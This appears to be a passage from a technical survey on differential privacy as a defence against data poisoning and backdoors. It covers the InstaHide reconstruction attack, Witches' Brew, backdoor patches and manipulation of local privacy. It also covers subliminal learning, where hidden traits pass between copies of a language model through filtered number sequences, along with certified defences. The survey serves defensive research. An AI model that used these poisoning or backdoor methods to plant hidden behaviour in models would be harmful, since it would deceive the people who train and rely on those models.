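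Other steps also affected rare cases. Before training, the team removed incomplete, implausible or extreme records, which made up less than 1.5% of the total. These included all records of mothers under 20 with more than three births, some of which may have been correct. Officials also refused to publish any row that appeared only once, even if it was synthetic. To meet this rule, the program deletes half of the unique rows and duplicates the rest. This makes the file look more private but does not strengthen the formal guarantee.

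That guarantee is weak. At ε = 9.98, an attacker's 1% suspicion about a birth could rise to 99.5%, and a mother who gave birth twice that year has an effective ε of about 20. Hod and Canetti acknowledge this, but say that the data in their trials was not good enough at an ε of 1 or less, and that experiments suggest an ε near 10 still protects against realistic attackers.

They are also open about their mistakes. One of them and an official added to the list of implausible records after looking at the real data, which the stated ε does not cover. They recalculated a private regression in every round when once would have been enough, which wasted 0.43 of the budget. In one test they used half the correct sensitivity and had to double the test's share of ε to compensate. They could not start over because running the program again would have used more budget than the ministry would accept.

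### Does hiding the generator add privacy?

The ministry published the synthetic births but kept the trained generator secret. Attacks on synthetic data often reveal less than the generator's ε would allow, so keeping the generator secret might give extra protection. In *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) study whether it does for linear regression, where they can calculate the privacy loss exactly in some cases.

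In this setting, the generator is a matrix W with noise of standard deviation σ added to each entry. It turns an input z, a list of d numbers, into a synthetic record Wz. If an attacker can choose z, hiding the generator may give no extra privacy. If replacing one person's data changes the matrix by μ, the synthetic record changes by μz, while its noise has standard deviation ‖z‖σ. When μz depends only on z's component in one direction, an attacker who points z in that direction learns as much from one synthetic record as from the whole matrix.

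Pierquin and colleagues prove that for every input, some pair of neighbouring datasets has this problem. They also show that if a generator is trained to convergence by noisy gradient descent, then for any two datasets that differ in one label, the attacker can find an input whose output reveals as much as the generator itself. A company that lets outsiders choose the inputs to its generator should therefore not count on extra privacy.

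Privacy improves if the inputs are random and stay secret. With d = 100, a random input is usually nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the change in the synthetic record is typically about a tenth as large relative to the noise. Pierquin and colleagues prove that releasing synthetic records is then more private than releasing the generator, as long as the number of records is much smaller than d.

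They say their results have limited practical impact. The proof covers only linear regression with noise added after training, and datasets for training models usually have far more records than the theorem allows. The Israeli file, for example, has 165,915 rows. Even if a similar result held for PrivBayes, it would probably not reduce the ε of 9.98.

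## Does randomised data protect a model from poisoned examples?

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what is released, whether or not the record is true. It therefore also limits the effect of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records in a training set. The protection is strong against a few false records but weakens quickly as their number grows.

Suppose an attacker wants the hospital's model to miss diabetes in one patient, and corrupts l of the 10,000 records before the hospital randomises them. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) let such an attacker alter, add or delete records. They assume the attacker knows every true record and how the learner works, but not how the random noise will turn out.

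### What group privacy guarantees

Ma and colleagues measure the attacker's failure with a cost C, which is never negative. In this example, C is 1 if the model diagnoses the patient correctly and 0 if it misses the disease. Write J(D) for the average cost over the randomiser's coin flips when the true data are D, and D′ for the poisoned version. By group privacy, for every threshold a,

Pr[C > a under D] ≤ e^(lε) · Pr[C > a under D′].

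The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve of Pr[C > a] as a rises from 0. Adding up the inequality over all values of a therefore gives

J(D′) ≥ e^(−lε) · J(D).

This guarantee holds for any model trained on the sanitised file, because training is post-processing. If an attacker poisons ten records, at least 37% of the cost remains at ε = 0.1, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.005% at ε = 1. Halving the cost takes at least seven poisoned records at ε = 0.1, but one may be enough at ε = 1.

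Group privacy also limits the attacker's chance of success, which l false records can multiply by at most e^(lε). If the model misses this patient 5% of the time without poisoning, ten false records at ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most 13.6%, whereas the bound on the cost would allow 65%. An attack on something the model almost always gets right is therefore harder than the bound on the cost alone suggests. Both limits are averages over the noise, and certifying a single prediction takes further work.

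A small δ makes little difference here. In the example with ten records at ε = 0.1, setting δ = 0.00001 lowers the guaranteed cost by less than 0.0001, provided the cost is at most 1.

The theorem is much less useful if the attacker controls 1% of the data. To stop 100 false records from more than halving the cost, the hospital would need an ε of about 0.007. If it randomised each label separately at that level, it would keep 50.2% of the labels and flip the rest. All 10,000 labels would then provide about as much information about the share of patients with a common disease as a tenth of one true label. A single count with noise added centrally would still be usable, with an average error of 144 patients.

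Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner, and succeeded when they could change enough records. Their attacks achieved less than the theorem allows, so differential privacy may be a better defence than the theorem guarantees, or stronger attacks may exist.

### InstaHide hid images without a guarantee

Enough noise to give a photograph a meaningful ε destroys the picture, so some researchers tried to disguise images by mixing them. In *InstaHide*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) average each private image with k − 1 others, using random weights, then flip the sign of each pixel value at random. In the version they consider safer, one of the other images is private and the remaining k − 2 come from a large public collection. The label is mixed too, for example 60% bird and 40% aeroplane. Each pass over the data uses new mixtures and sign flips.

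Huang and colleagues knew that mixing alone was unsafe. An attacker can spot mixtures that share a private image, because they resemble each other more than mixtures that do not, and can test public images one at a time to see which ones went into a mixture. Huang and colleagues expected the sign flips to prevent both attacks. Slides from Princeton University (2020) include a conjecture that recovering a private image would take about N^(k−2) steps, where N is the number of public images. For a million public images and k = 6, that is 10^24 steps.

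InstaHide had no proof of this and no differential privacy guarantee, but it won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, worth $50,000 according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) had already broken it in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*. Carlini (2020) called the award "a grave error" in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*.

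Their attack works as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the sign flips.
2. Train a neural network on other images to recognise whether two encodings share a private image. It was right 91% of the time.
3. Use this network to sort the encodings into groups, one for each private image.
4. Find the set of private images that best explains all the encodings together. The mixed labels reveal most of the weights.

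Huang and colleagues published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images, with six images mixed into each encoding (k = 6). The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images in under an hour. The attack works better when more images are mixed in, because it treats the public images as noise, and the average of many images looks more like ordinary random noise.

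Releasing only one encoding of each private image might not help. An attacker who knows the public collection can use another attack to identify the public images in a mixture and subtract them. With k = 4, this attack found all three public images in 69% of cases.

Carlini and colleagues also prove that if a learner can do even slightly better than guessing from encoded data, an attacker can tell apart the encodings of some two datasets that differ in one record. The attacker's advantage over guessing may be only about 1/n. This agrees with the earlier argument that a useful release needs an ε well above 1/n, so the result rules out perfect secrecy for useful encodings but not differential privacy.

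### Does mixing k images make privacy k times stronger?

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sign flips with Laplace noise and uses the result as a defence against poisoning. It draws k of the n training images at random, averages them with equal weights and adds noise of scale σ to each pixel value. It repeats this T times to make a new training set.

They measure the images on a scale where the ℓ1 diameter Δ₁ is 1. Changing one image then moves an average of k images by at most 1/k, and any given image has a probability of k/n of being in a mixture. They prove that the release satisfies ε-DP with

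ε = T · ln(1 − k/n + (k/n) · e^(1/(kσ))) ≤ T/(kσ).

Their theorem takes the larger of two such expressions, but this one is always the larger.

Borgnia and colleagues conclude that mixing makes the guarantee at least k times stronger than adding noise to each image separately, for which ε = 1/σ. This comparison holds if the data holder releases a single mixed image (T = 1), but a training set needs many. If the data holder releases as many mixed images as there were originals, each original appears in k mixtures on average. Each appearance is k times better protected, but having k of them cancels the benefit.

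This also follows from the formula. Because the logarithm is concave, the formula's logarithmic term is at least (k/n) · 1/(kσ), or 1/(nσ). With T = n, ε is therefore at least 1/σ, the value the data holder would get by adding noise to each original once, without mixing.

The next table uses n = T = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Noise scale σ, with Δ₁ = 1 | ε with noise on each image once | ε with random draws, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
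|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 2,900 | 107 | 26 |
| 0.00002, or 16/255 per pixel value | 49,000 | 2.4 billion | 1.2 billion | 610 million |

Mixing reduces ε compared with random draws of single images, sometimes by far more than a factor of k. The values of ε are so large because the draws are random, so the theorem must cover the case where the same image appears in every mixture. If a data holder used each image in exactly k mixtures, ε would return to 1/σ.

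The last row uses the noise level that Borgnia and colleagues found most effective in one of their main tests. At an ε of 49,000, the poisoning bound gives no useful protection against even a single false image. Training normally draws new mixtures in each pass over the data, so their 40 passes would make T 40 times larger. The theorem also covers only values that receive noise, so no finite ε covers a release that includes mixed labels without noise.

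Borgnia and colleagues write that their theory predicts the success of the defence "surprisingly well". The calculated ε and the attack's success both fall as the noise increases, so the theory may help to rank settings, but the values of ε are far too large to explain why the defence works.

### Tests against targeted attacks

The defence worked quite well in experiments. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested mixing without noise against an attack called Witches' Brew. This attack alters 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, so that the trained model misclassifies one chosen image. The altered images keep their correct labels and look normal.

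The comparison covered several ways of altering images during training. Cutout blanks out a random patch. CutMix pastes a patch from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. MaxUp makes several altered copies of an image, here with cutout, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. The adaptive attacker in the table prepares the poison using a model trained with the same defence.

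| Defence | Basic attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixing two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixing four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

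None of the mixing methods here adds noise, so none satisfies ε-DP for any ε, and something other than the privacy guarantee must be stopping the attack. Mixing dilutes each poisoned image with other images, most of them clean, and makes the model less likely to fit one odd image as a special case.

The weaker defences have no accuracy trade-off, as the paper's title states, but the two best ones lower accuracy by about 5 and 6 percentage points. Each result comes from only 20 runs, so a rate of 5% means a single success. CutMix appears to do better against the adaptive attacker than against the basic one, which suggests that differences of three or four runs may be due to chance or that the adaptive attack was poorly tuned.

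The comparison with DP-SGD depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. The 2021 paper reports that attacks succeed 5% of the time against mixing four images and 86% of the time against DP-SGD. The 5% is for an attacker who doesn't know about the mixing, while the 86% matches the earlier result for an attacker who adapts to DP-SGD. The paper's version of DP-SGD also clips the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient, so it does not have the usual privacy guarantee.

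When Borgnia and colleagues added Laplace noise with an average size of 16/255 to MaxUp, the adaptive attack stopped working altogether. A likely reason is that the noise was as large as the biggest change the attacker could make to a pixel value. An attacker who could make larger changes might still succeed.

A backdoor attack makes a model misclassify any image that carries a trigger. In one test, the trigger was a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, which the attacker added to training images from one class. When 10% of the class had the patch, the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time without a defence, 23.9% with mixing and 7.0% with CutMix. With two methods that try to filter out suspicious examples, the success rates were 44% and 48%.

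When the attacker patched every image in the class, averaging pairs of images had no effect, and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. CutMix reduced the success rate to 14.1%. Averaging leaves a faint patch visible, whereas CutMix often cuts the patch up or covers it. The filters had no clean images in that class to compare the patched ones with.

### Tests of private training against backdoors

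Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested methods that have a privacy guarantee. They added a patch to images from one class and gave them the label of another. When they altered half of the class, or about 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, an unprotected model misclassified 98% of patched test images. Two-stage training with RRWithPrior at ε = 1 reduced this to 39%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 91% to 78%.

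Private training worked much better against smaller attacks. The next table is for an attacker who alters 10% of the class, or about 500 images. It gives the largest ε at which the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time.

| Method | What ε covers | Largest ε | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | The whole record | 2 | 88.7% | 140 seconds |
| ALIBI | The label | 2 | 89.5% | 59 seconds |
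| Two-stage training | The label | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 seconds |
| PATE without noise | Nothing | No limit | 85.0% | 220 seconds |

The theorem cannot explain these results either, because with 500 false records at ε = 2 it guarantees only that the attacker's cost is at least e^(−1000) of its original value. Razmi and colleagues used a fixed patch that was not designed to defeat any of these methods, so a more careful attacker might do better.

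In the tests, PATE without noise resisted backdoors best, although it gives no privacy. The student model learns only from images on which enough of the separately trained teacher models agree. Splitting the data and requiring agreement is evidently a good defence even without noise. For DP-SGD, the clipping limit, optimiser and learning rate all affected the results, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether it stops backdoors.

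Under label privacy, the poisoning bound covers only changes to labels. It compares a training set of patched images with false labels to one where the same patched images have their true labels. This covers most of the harm from an ordinary backdoor, but none of the harm from Witches' Brew, which does not change any labels.

Flipping labels also does not remove a backdoor if enough records carry it. Suppose 500 images have a patch and the false label "frog", and the data holder applies plain flipping to ten classes at ε = 1. About 116 of them will keep the label "frog", compared with about 43 for each other class. "Frog" remains the most common label for patched images, and a good enough learner could learn this association the same way it recovers true patterns. With only 20 patched images, about five would keep the label "frog" and about two would get each of the other labels, a difference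 that is much harder to detect.

### Dishonest participants in the local model

The poisoning bound applies when the attacker changes records before a trusted data holder randomises them. In the local model, a dishonest participant can skip the randomiser and send whatever they like, so the bound does not apply to their messages. Lowering ε makes this problem worse.

To correct for the flips, an analyst counts each "diabetic" answer as e^ε/(e^ε − 1) patients and subtracts 1/(e^ε − 1) for each "not diabetic" answer. Honest answers average out to the right total. Someone who always sends "diabetic" adds the full amount:

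| ε | Patients added by one false "diabetic" message |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 100.5 |

Suppose a million people report whether they have diabetes, with their answers randomised at ε = 0.1, and 10,000 healthy participants want to inflate the result. If they claim to have diabetes but randomise that answer as instructed, they add about 10,000 patients to the estimate, roughly the standard error due to randomisation. If they skip the randomisation and all send "diabetic", they add about 105,000. In a larger survey, randomisation would cause less percentage-point error, but the same share of attackers would still shift the estimate by as many percentage points.

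Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) prove in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that this weakness affects every non-interactive local method, including ones more sophisticated than randomised response. Local privacy makes each message almost independent of the sender's data, so an accurate analyst must respond strongly to small changes in the messages, which an attacker can cause.

The problem grows with the number of possible answers, d. If m of n participants are dishonest, they can distort the estimated shares of the answers by about m√d/(εn), up to logarithmic factors. This is √d/ε times the distortion they could cause if they only lied about their data. With 10,000 possible words and ε = 1, attackers who make up about 1% of participants could make the estimated frequencies useless, ignoring constants.

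Some existing methods are much easier to manipulate than others that are equally accurate when everyone is honest. Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that participants' devices run the randomiser correctly, or using cryptographic methods that come closer to the central model.

In the shuffle model, a trusted shuffler removes names and mixes everyone's messages before the analyst sees them, so each person can add much less noise. But because the messages are anonymous, an attacker can send many fake ones. In one counting method, a single attacker can add up to about n fake bits without being detected.

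*Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect poisoning attacks and repair the damage. The method splits participants into two halves, then keeps splitting each group in half until every group contains one person. Every group, large or small, runs the counting method separately. If a group's total differs too much from the sum of its two subgroups' totals, the analyst discards it and uses the subgroups' totals instead. A flood of fake messages then spoils only the groups that contain the attacker.

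Without attackers, the error is of the same order as before. With one attacker, the error of a simple count grows from a constant to about (log n)³, and k attackers multiply this by k. The defence works for counts, sums and other queries where the answers for two groups add up to the answer for both, but a trained model is not such a query. The defence also cannot detect someone who follows every step but lies about their own data.

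### Signals spread over every record

The poisoning bound compares a clean dataset with one in which l records have changed. If the attacker writes all n records, the bound becomes e^(−nε), which is too small to be useful for any dataset that people can learn from. A harmful pattern that runs through the whole dataset survives randomisation because it does not depend on any one record, just as the link between smoking and cancer would survive in medical data.

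Such a pattern can be invisible in any one record. In one example of subliminal learning, a language model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to cats. When researchers fine-tune another copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, it often starts to prefer cats too.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of this effect to a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activations. The instruction causes the shift in the first model, and training on the numbers produces a similar shift in the second. Removing the shift from the first model while it wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the effect. The effect occurs mainly between copies of the same model, because other models represent the same trait differently.

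If one supplier contributes 10,000 poisoned examples, each randomised at ε = 0.1, the bound on their combined influence is a factor of e^1000, which is too large to be useful. A data holder could instead treat everything from one supplier as a single record, but hiding the whole contribution of one supplier out of five would also hide most of what a model could learn from the data.

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) considers suppliers who may corrupt every example they provide. Its method uses agreement between suppliers instead of added noise. It trains a separate model on each supplier's data, and these models then rewrite all the responses together. In the simplest version, each possible next word gets the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and these probabilities are rescaled to total 1. A new model learns from the rewritten responses.

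In one experiment, data from two suppliers taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but one supplier's number sequences also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other's a preference for eagles. The method kept the jokes and suppressed the animal preferences. This works only if the useful behaviour comes from more suppliers than any one unwanted behaviour. If most suppliers generate their data with the same model, they may all pass on the same hidden trait, which the method would then keep.

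## When can randomisation certify a prediction or remove a backdoor?

The hospital can use randomised smoothing to check whether one particular patient would get the same diagnosis if some training records were false, which the poisoning bound on the average cost cannot show. The hospital makes many randomised copies of its training set, trains a separate model on each, and gives the patient the diagnosis that most of the models choose. If the majority is large enough, no attacker who stays within a stated limit can overturn it. A proof of this for one prediction is called a certificate.

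### How large a majority is needed?

Suppose the randomiser satisfies ε-DP, and a share p of all the models it could lead to would say that a patient has diabetes. If an attacker alters r records, group privacy lets the share that disagree, 1 − p, grow by a factor of at most e^(rε). The diagnosis keeps its majority as long as that share stays below one half, so it is safe if

p > 1 − e^(−rε)/2.

| rε | Majority needed |
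|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.7% |
| 1 | 81.6% |
| 2 | 93.2% |
| 5 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 99.998% |

A majority of 82% therefore withstands ten altered records at ε = 0.1, but only one at ε = 1.

The hospital has to estimate p from the models it trains. If 10,000 models all agree, the hospital can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.07% of all possible models would disagree. By the formula, this is enough for the prediction to withstand six altered records at ε = 1, or 65 at ε = 0.1. But models trained on labels flipped at ε = 0.1 are unlikely to be unanimous.

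Group privacy overstates what an attacker can do. If the attacker changes ten yes/no labels and the hospital flips labels at ε = 1, at most 0.002% of the models may disagree under the group privacy formula. The formula assumes that every copy favours the attacker by the full factor of e^10, but only the copies in which all ten false labels survive do so, about 4% of the total. An exact calculation over all patterns of flips raises the permitted disagreement to 0.13%, so 10,000 unanimous models can withstand ten changed labels.

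The same randomiser can provide both certificates and privacy, but publishing the many copies needed for a certificate would weaken the privacy guarantee. Each copy is a fresh randomisation of the same records, so publishing 10,000 copies at ε = 1 would give a total ε of 10,000. The hospital would therefore have to keep the copies to itself, and a researcher who downloads a single sanitised file cannot compute a certificate from it.

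### What to randomise

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) compares the main ways to randomise training data. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) randomly flipped labels, which protects only against false labels. RAB (Maurice Weber and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to every training example, and its guarantee holds only if the combined size of all the attacker's changes stays within a limit. In bagging, which Jinyuan Jia and colleagues analysed in 2021, each model trains on k records drawn at random, with replacement. BagFlip (2022) combines bagging with random changes to features and labels.

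Bagging works because most models never see a false record. If an attacker alters m of n records, the share of models that see at least one is

1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

In the worst case, every model trained on an altered record switches from the winning label to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if its lead is more than twice the share of such models. Suppose the hospital trains each model on 100 of its 10,000 records. Ten altered records would appear in the training data of 9.5% of the models, so a lead of more than 19 percentage points is enough. With 70 altered records, even a unanimous vote is not safe. Training each model on only 30 records raises the limit to 228 altered records, but few models can learn much from 30 patients.

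Bagging is useless for privacy because every bag contains real records. It satisfies (ε,δ)-DP with ε = 0, but with 100 records per bag δ is about 1%, which is far too high for privacy. A δ of 1% is acceptable for certifying a prediction, because a few models can be completely corrupted as long as most are not.

### Attacks on both the training data and the test input

A backdoor attacker alters the training data and also adds a trigger to the test input. To certify a prediction against this, the data holder has to randomise both, then work out how much an attacker could affect the prediction by changing them.

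Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, do this with privacy profiles. A privacy profile gives the smallest δ for every value of ε, written δ(ε), instead of a single pair. In a vote between two labels, a prediction is safe if some value of ε, which may be negative, satisfies

e^(−ε) · (p − δ(ε)) > 1/2.

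Profiles are useful because a computer can combine them even when the steps use very different kinds of randomness. For each step, it calculates the distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is with one input than with another. The losses from independent steps add up, so the computer can calculate the distribution of their total and derive the combined profile from it.

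One case has a simple formula. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) splits the training set into N parts and trains one model on each. If false records reach R of the parts and the noise on the test input has the profile δ_test, the combined profile for ε ≥ 0 is

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_test(ε).

Suppose false records reach 20 of 100 parts. Without a trigger, a 70% majority is enough to certify the prediction. If the attacker can also add a trigger that moves the test image by half the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on it, the majority must be 83.5%. With the same trigger but no false records, it must be 69%.

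Saxena and colleagues also certify models trained with DP-SGD. They treat each mix of added and removed records as a separate case, which gives stronger certificates than using one bound for all mixes. This requires checking R + 1 cases for R changes. They correct an earlier analysis by Liu and colleagues (2023), which did not account for several false records being able to move the gradients further than one can. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their certificates were stronger than those from the earlier type of accounting.

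The guarantees still cover only a small number of added or removed images. For their CIFAR-10 settings, Saxena and colleagues note that each training step behaves much like adding ordinary Gaussian noise. On that approximation, after eight passes over the data, a vote between two labels needs a majority of 83% to withstand 20 added or removed images and 99.2% to withstand 50, which is 0.1% of the training set. Longer training weakens the certificate because false records can influence the model at every step. After 15 passes, the majority needed to withstand 20 images rises to 90%.

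Estimating these majorities is slow because it requires training many models with DP-SGD, whereas DPA needs only one model for each part of the training data. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that robustness can also reduce accuracy.

### Combining subsampling, feature noise and label flipping

Rose and Oprea randomise the data and place no conditions on the training method. They train each model on a random bag of k records, with noise added to the features and, optionally, labels flipped at random. They also add noise to the test input. The data holder sets separate limits on how many records the attacker alters, how far each one moves, whether its label can change, and how far the test input moves.

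Their certificates use f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are by averaging a function of their ratio. A privacy profile is a family of f-divergences, so the two frameworks use the same mathematics. Total variation is a simpler f-divergence, equal to the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

The number of altered records in a bag, s, follows a binomial distribution. If each altered record moves by at most c, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, the total variation for a bag with s altered records is at most

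2Φ(c√s/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Averaging this over s gives a bound on how far the vote can move.

Suppose an attacker alters 100 of the hospital's 10,000 records, again with 100 records per bag. Bagging alone cannot certify anything, because 63% of the models are trained on at least one altered record. If the attacker moves each altered record by at most half of σ and leaves its label unchanged, adding noise limits the shift in the vote to about 15 percentage points, so a majority of 66% is safe. Against large changes, the noise has to be so strong that the models learn little, and Rose and Oprea then recommend bagging without noise.

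The next table shows the settings for their backdoor tests, which used pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker could move each altered image, and the test image, by up to the distance in the last column, but could not change labels.

| Data | Training images | Models | Images per bag | Noise σ | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.75 or 1 | 1 |
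| MNIST, all digits | 60,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 0.75 or 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and birds | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.35 or 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 or 0.75 | 0.5 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds. On the digits 1 and 7, it was still above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images, or about 260. RAB gave no useful certificates when the attacker could alter more than 0.5%, because it trains on every altered image, whereas each bag contains only a few.

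This clearly improves on RAB, but 45% accuracy is too low to be useful for a task with two possible answers. A rule that always answers "1" would be right on about half the test images, and poisoning the training data could not change its answers.

In separate tests, the attacker could change labels but not the test image, and the data holder kept each label with probability 90%. Label noise improved on bagging only for the two binary classification tasks. For the digits 1 and 7, combining strong feature noise with label noise gave certificates for up to 3.5% of the training set. Rose and Oprea explain that an image remains informative when every pixel is noisy because it has many pixels, but it has only one label.

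Certification also lowers accuracy when nobody has attacked the data. In the tests where the attacker altered only training images, bagging without noise always had the highest accuracy on clean data. Even without noise, bagging trains each model on only a small part of the training set. The method needs a lot of computation too. Training 10,000 networks for 200 passes over bags of 300 digits requires 600 million image presentations, about 500 times as many as training one network on all of MNIST for 20 passes.

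The permitted changes are also smaller than those in common attacks. A 4 × 4-pixel patch, like the backdoor trigger Borgnia and colleagues used, can move a colour image by up to 6.9, well beyond the limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Witches' Brew can move each image by up to 3.5. Bagging alone places no limit on how much a training image changes, but it doesn't cover a trigger in the test image.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

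Smoothing protects a hospital that trains its own models. If the hospital buys a model instead, the supplier may have built in a backdoor, such as one that gives certain people a low risk score. Inspection may not help, because Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a supplier can plant backdoors that nobody can detect without breaking standard cryptography.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that the hospital can sometimes remove a backdoor anyway. The paper assumes the model is accurate on nearly all inputs, which the hospital can check on a random sample, but may be wrong on any inputs the supplier chose. Adding noise to a patient's features and taking a majority vote of the model's answers would not be safe, because the supplier could have corrupted the answers for everyone similar to that patient with hardly any effect on overall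 accuracy.

Their method queries the model about random patients instead, and uses the model's answers to work out the one for the real patient. This technique, called random self-reduction, requires a known relationship between the answers for different patients. The simplest case is a risk score that is close to a linear function of n features, with patients spread evenly over a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points).

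For a patient at point x*, the hospital does the following:

1. It picks a point x at random from the region.
2. It draws a line from x* through x to the edge of the region.
3. It picks another point x′ on that line, in such a way that x′ is also evenly distributed over the region as a whole.
4. It asks the model for the scores at x and x′.
5. It extends the straight line through those two scores back to x* and reads off the score there.
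6. It repeats all this with new random points and takes the median.

Taken separately, x and x′ are each an ordinary random input, so the model is probably right about both, whatever the supplier did at x*. If 10% of pairs gave a bad answer, the median answer from 25 pairs would be bad less than one time in a million.

Picking x′ evenly along the line in step 3 would be wrong. In a 20-dimensional ball, only about one point in a million lies within half the radius of the centre, so if x* is at the centre, x′ must nearly always be close to the edge.

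As a result, both points tend to be far from x* and close to each other, which magnifies small errors. Suppose the model gives a score of 38 at distance 9 from the patient and 40 at distance 10. The score rises by 2 per unit, so the patient's own score, at distance 0, is 20. If each score were off by 0.1, at 38.1 and 39.9, the answer would be 21.9, an error of 1.9.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the supplied model's scores are within δ/(20n) of the truth on nearly all inputs, then for every patient the result is, with high probability, within δ of a score that does not depend on that model. With n = 20 features, the supplied model must be 400 times as precise as the answer the hospital wants. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method multiplies errors by about n^0.9 instead of n. It also uses some correctly labelled records to remove any systematic bias from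 the supplier.

The basic method needs no labelled records, and the number of queries it makes does not depend on n. Goldwasser and colleagues compare their aim with that of differential privacy. They want a backdoor to make almost no difference to the output, whereas differential privacy requires this of a person's record.

### Polynomials and decision trees

For a polynomial of degree d, the hospital needs d + 1 random points on a line through x*. It fits a curve to the model's outputs at those points and reads off the curve's value at x*. Errors can now grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, which is 6,400 for 20 features and d = 2, ignoring constants.

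Another method works for yes/no features and produces an entire clean model. Any function of such features is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether an odd or even number of the features in some set are "yes". Goldwasser and colleagues call a function Fourier-heavy if all its nonzero weights are at least some threshold τ in size. If the supplied model is close enough to such a function, every parity with a nonzero weight in the function must have a weight of at least τ/2 in size in the model. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find these parities by querying the model. The hospital then estimates their weights from its own labelled records, so the supplier has no influence on the result.

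Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy. If their depth is at most log₂ n, where n is the number of features, removing a backdoor takes polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that learning such trees from random examples alone takes more than polynomial time. However, the removal method requires the supplied model to be wrong on at most about 1/n² of inputs, which is 0.4% for 16 features and a depth of 4, ignoring constants.

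### Do natural data meet the conditions?

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution, because in some distributions the answers for other patients give no information about the answer for x*.

The hospital's data only partly meet the conditions. Many clinical risk scores are roughly linear, but patients are not spread evenly over the possible combinations of features. A random combination might describe a two-year-old with a 40-year smoking history. The hospital can test the model only on real patients, so the supplier could make it accurate for them and wrong on such combinations. And if a score is linear in 20 features, the hospital could fit its own model with a few hundred labelled records.

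Photographs are much further from meeting the conditions. A random point in the space of pixel values looks like static, and whether an image shows a truck or a frog is not close to a linear function of its pixels. Even if that function were close to linear, an image has 3,072 pixel values, so the supplied model would have to be about 61,000 times as precise as the final answer.

### When a random input carries the backdoor

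Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a different game. The attacker changes a model's answer on one randomly drawn input, while changing its answers on at most a share ε of all inputs (this ε is unrelated to privacy). The defender has to recognise that the answer for that input has changed. Defence depends on the VC dimension of the class of possible rules.

If computing time is no concern, the defender can draw fresh inputs, label them with the suspect model, learn a rule from them and compare the rule's prediction with the model's answer. This works if the sample is large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no corrupted inputs, so the fraction of corrupted inputs, ε, has to be well below 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a linear yes/no rule with 20 features, the VC dimension is 21, and about 2,100 examples can reduce the learned rule's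 error to 1%. If the attacker has changed one input in 100,000, there is a 2% chance that any of those examples is corrupted.

The two models of defence differ in several other ways:

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the population and the true rule | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to classify | The attacker | Chance |
| True labels | May be noisy | Follow a rule in the class exactly |
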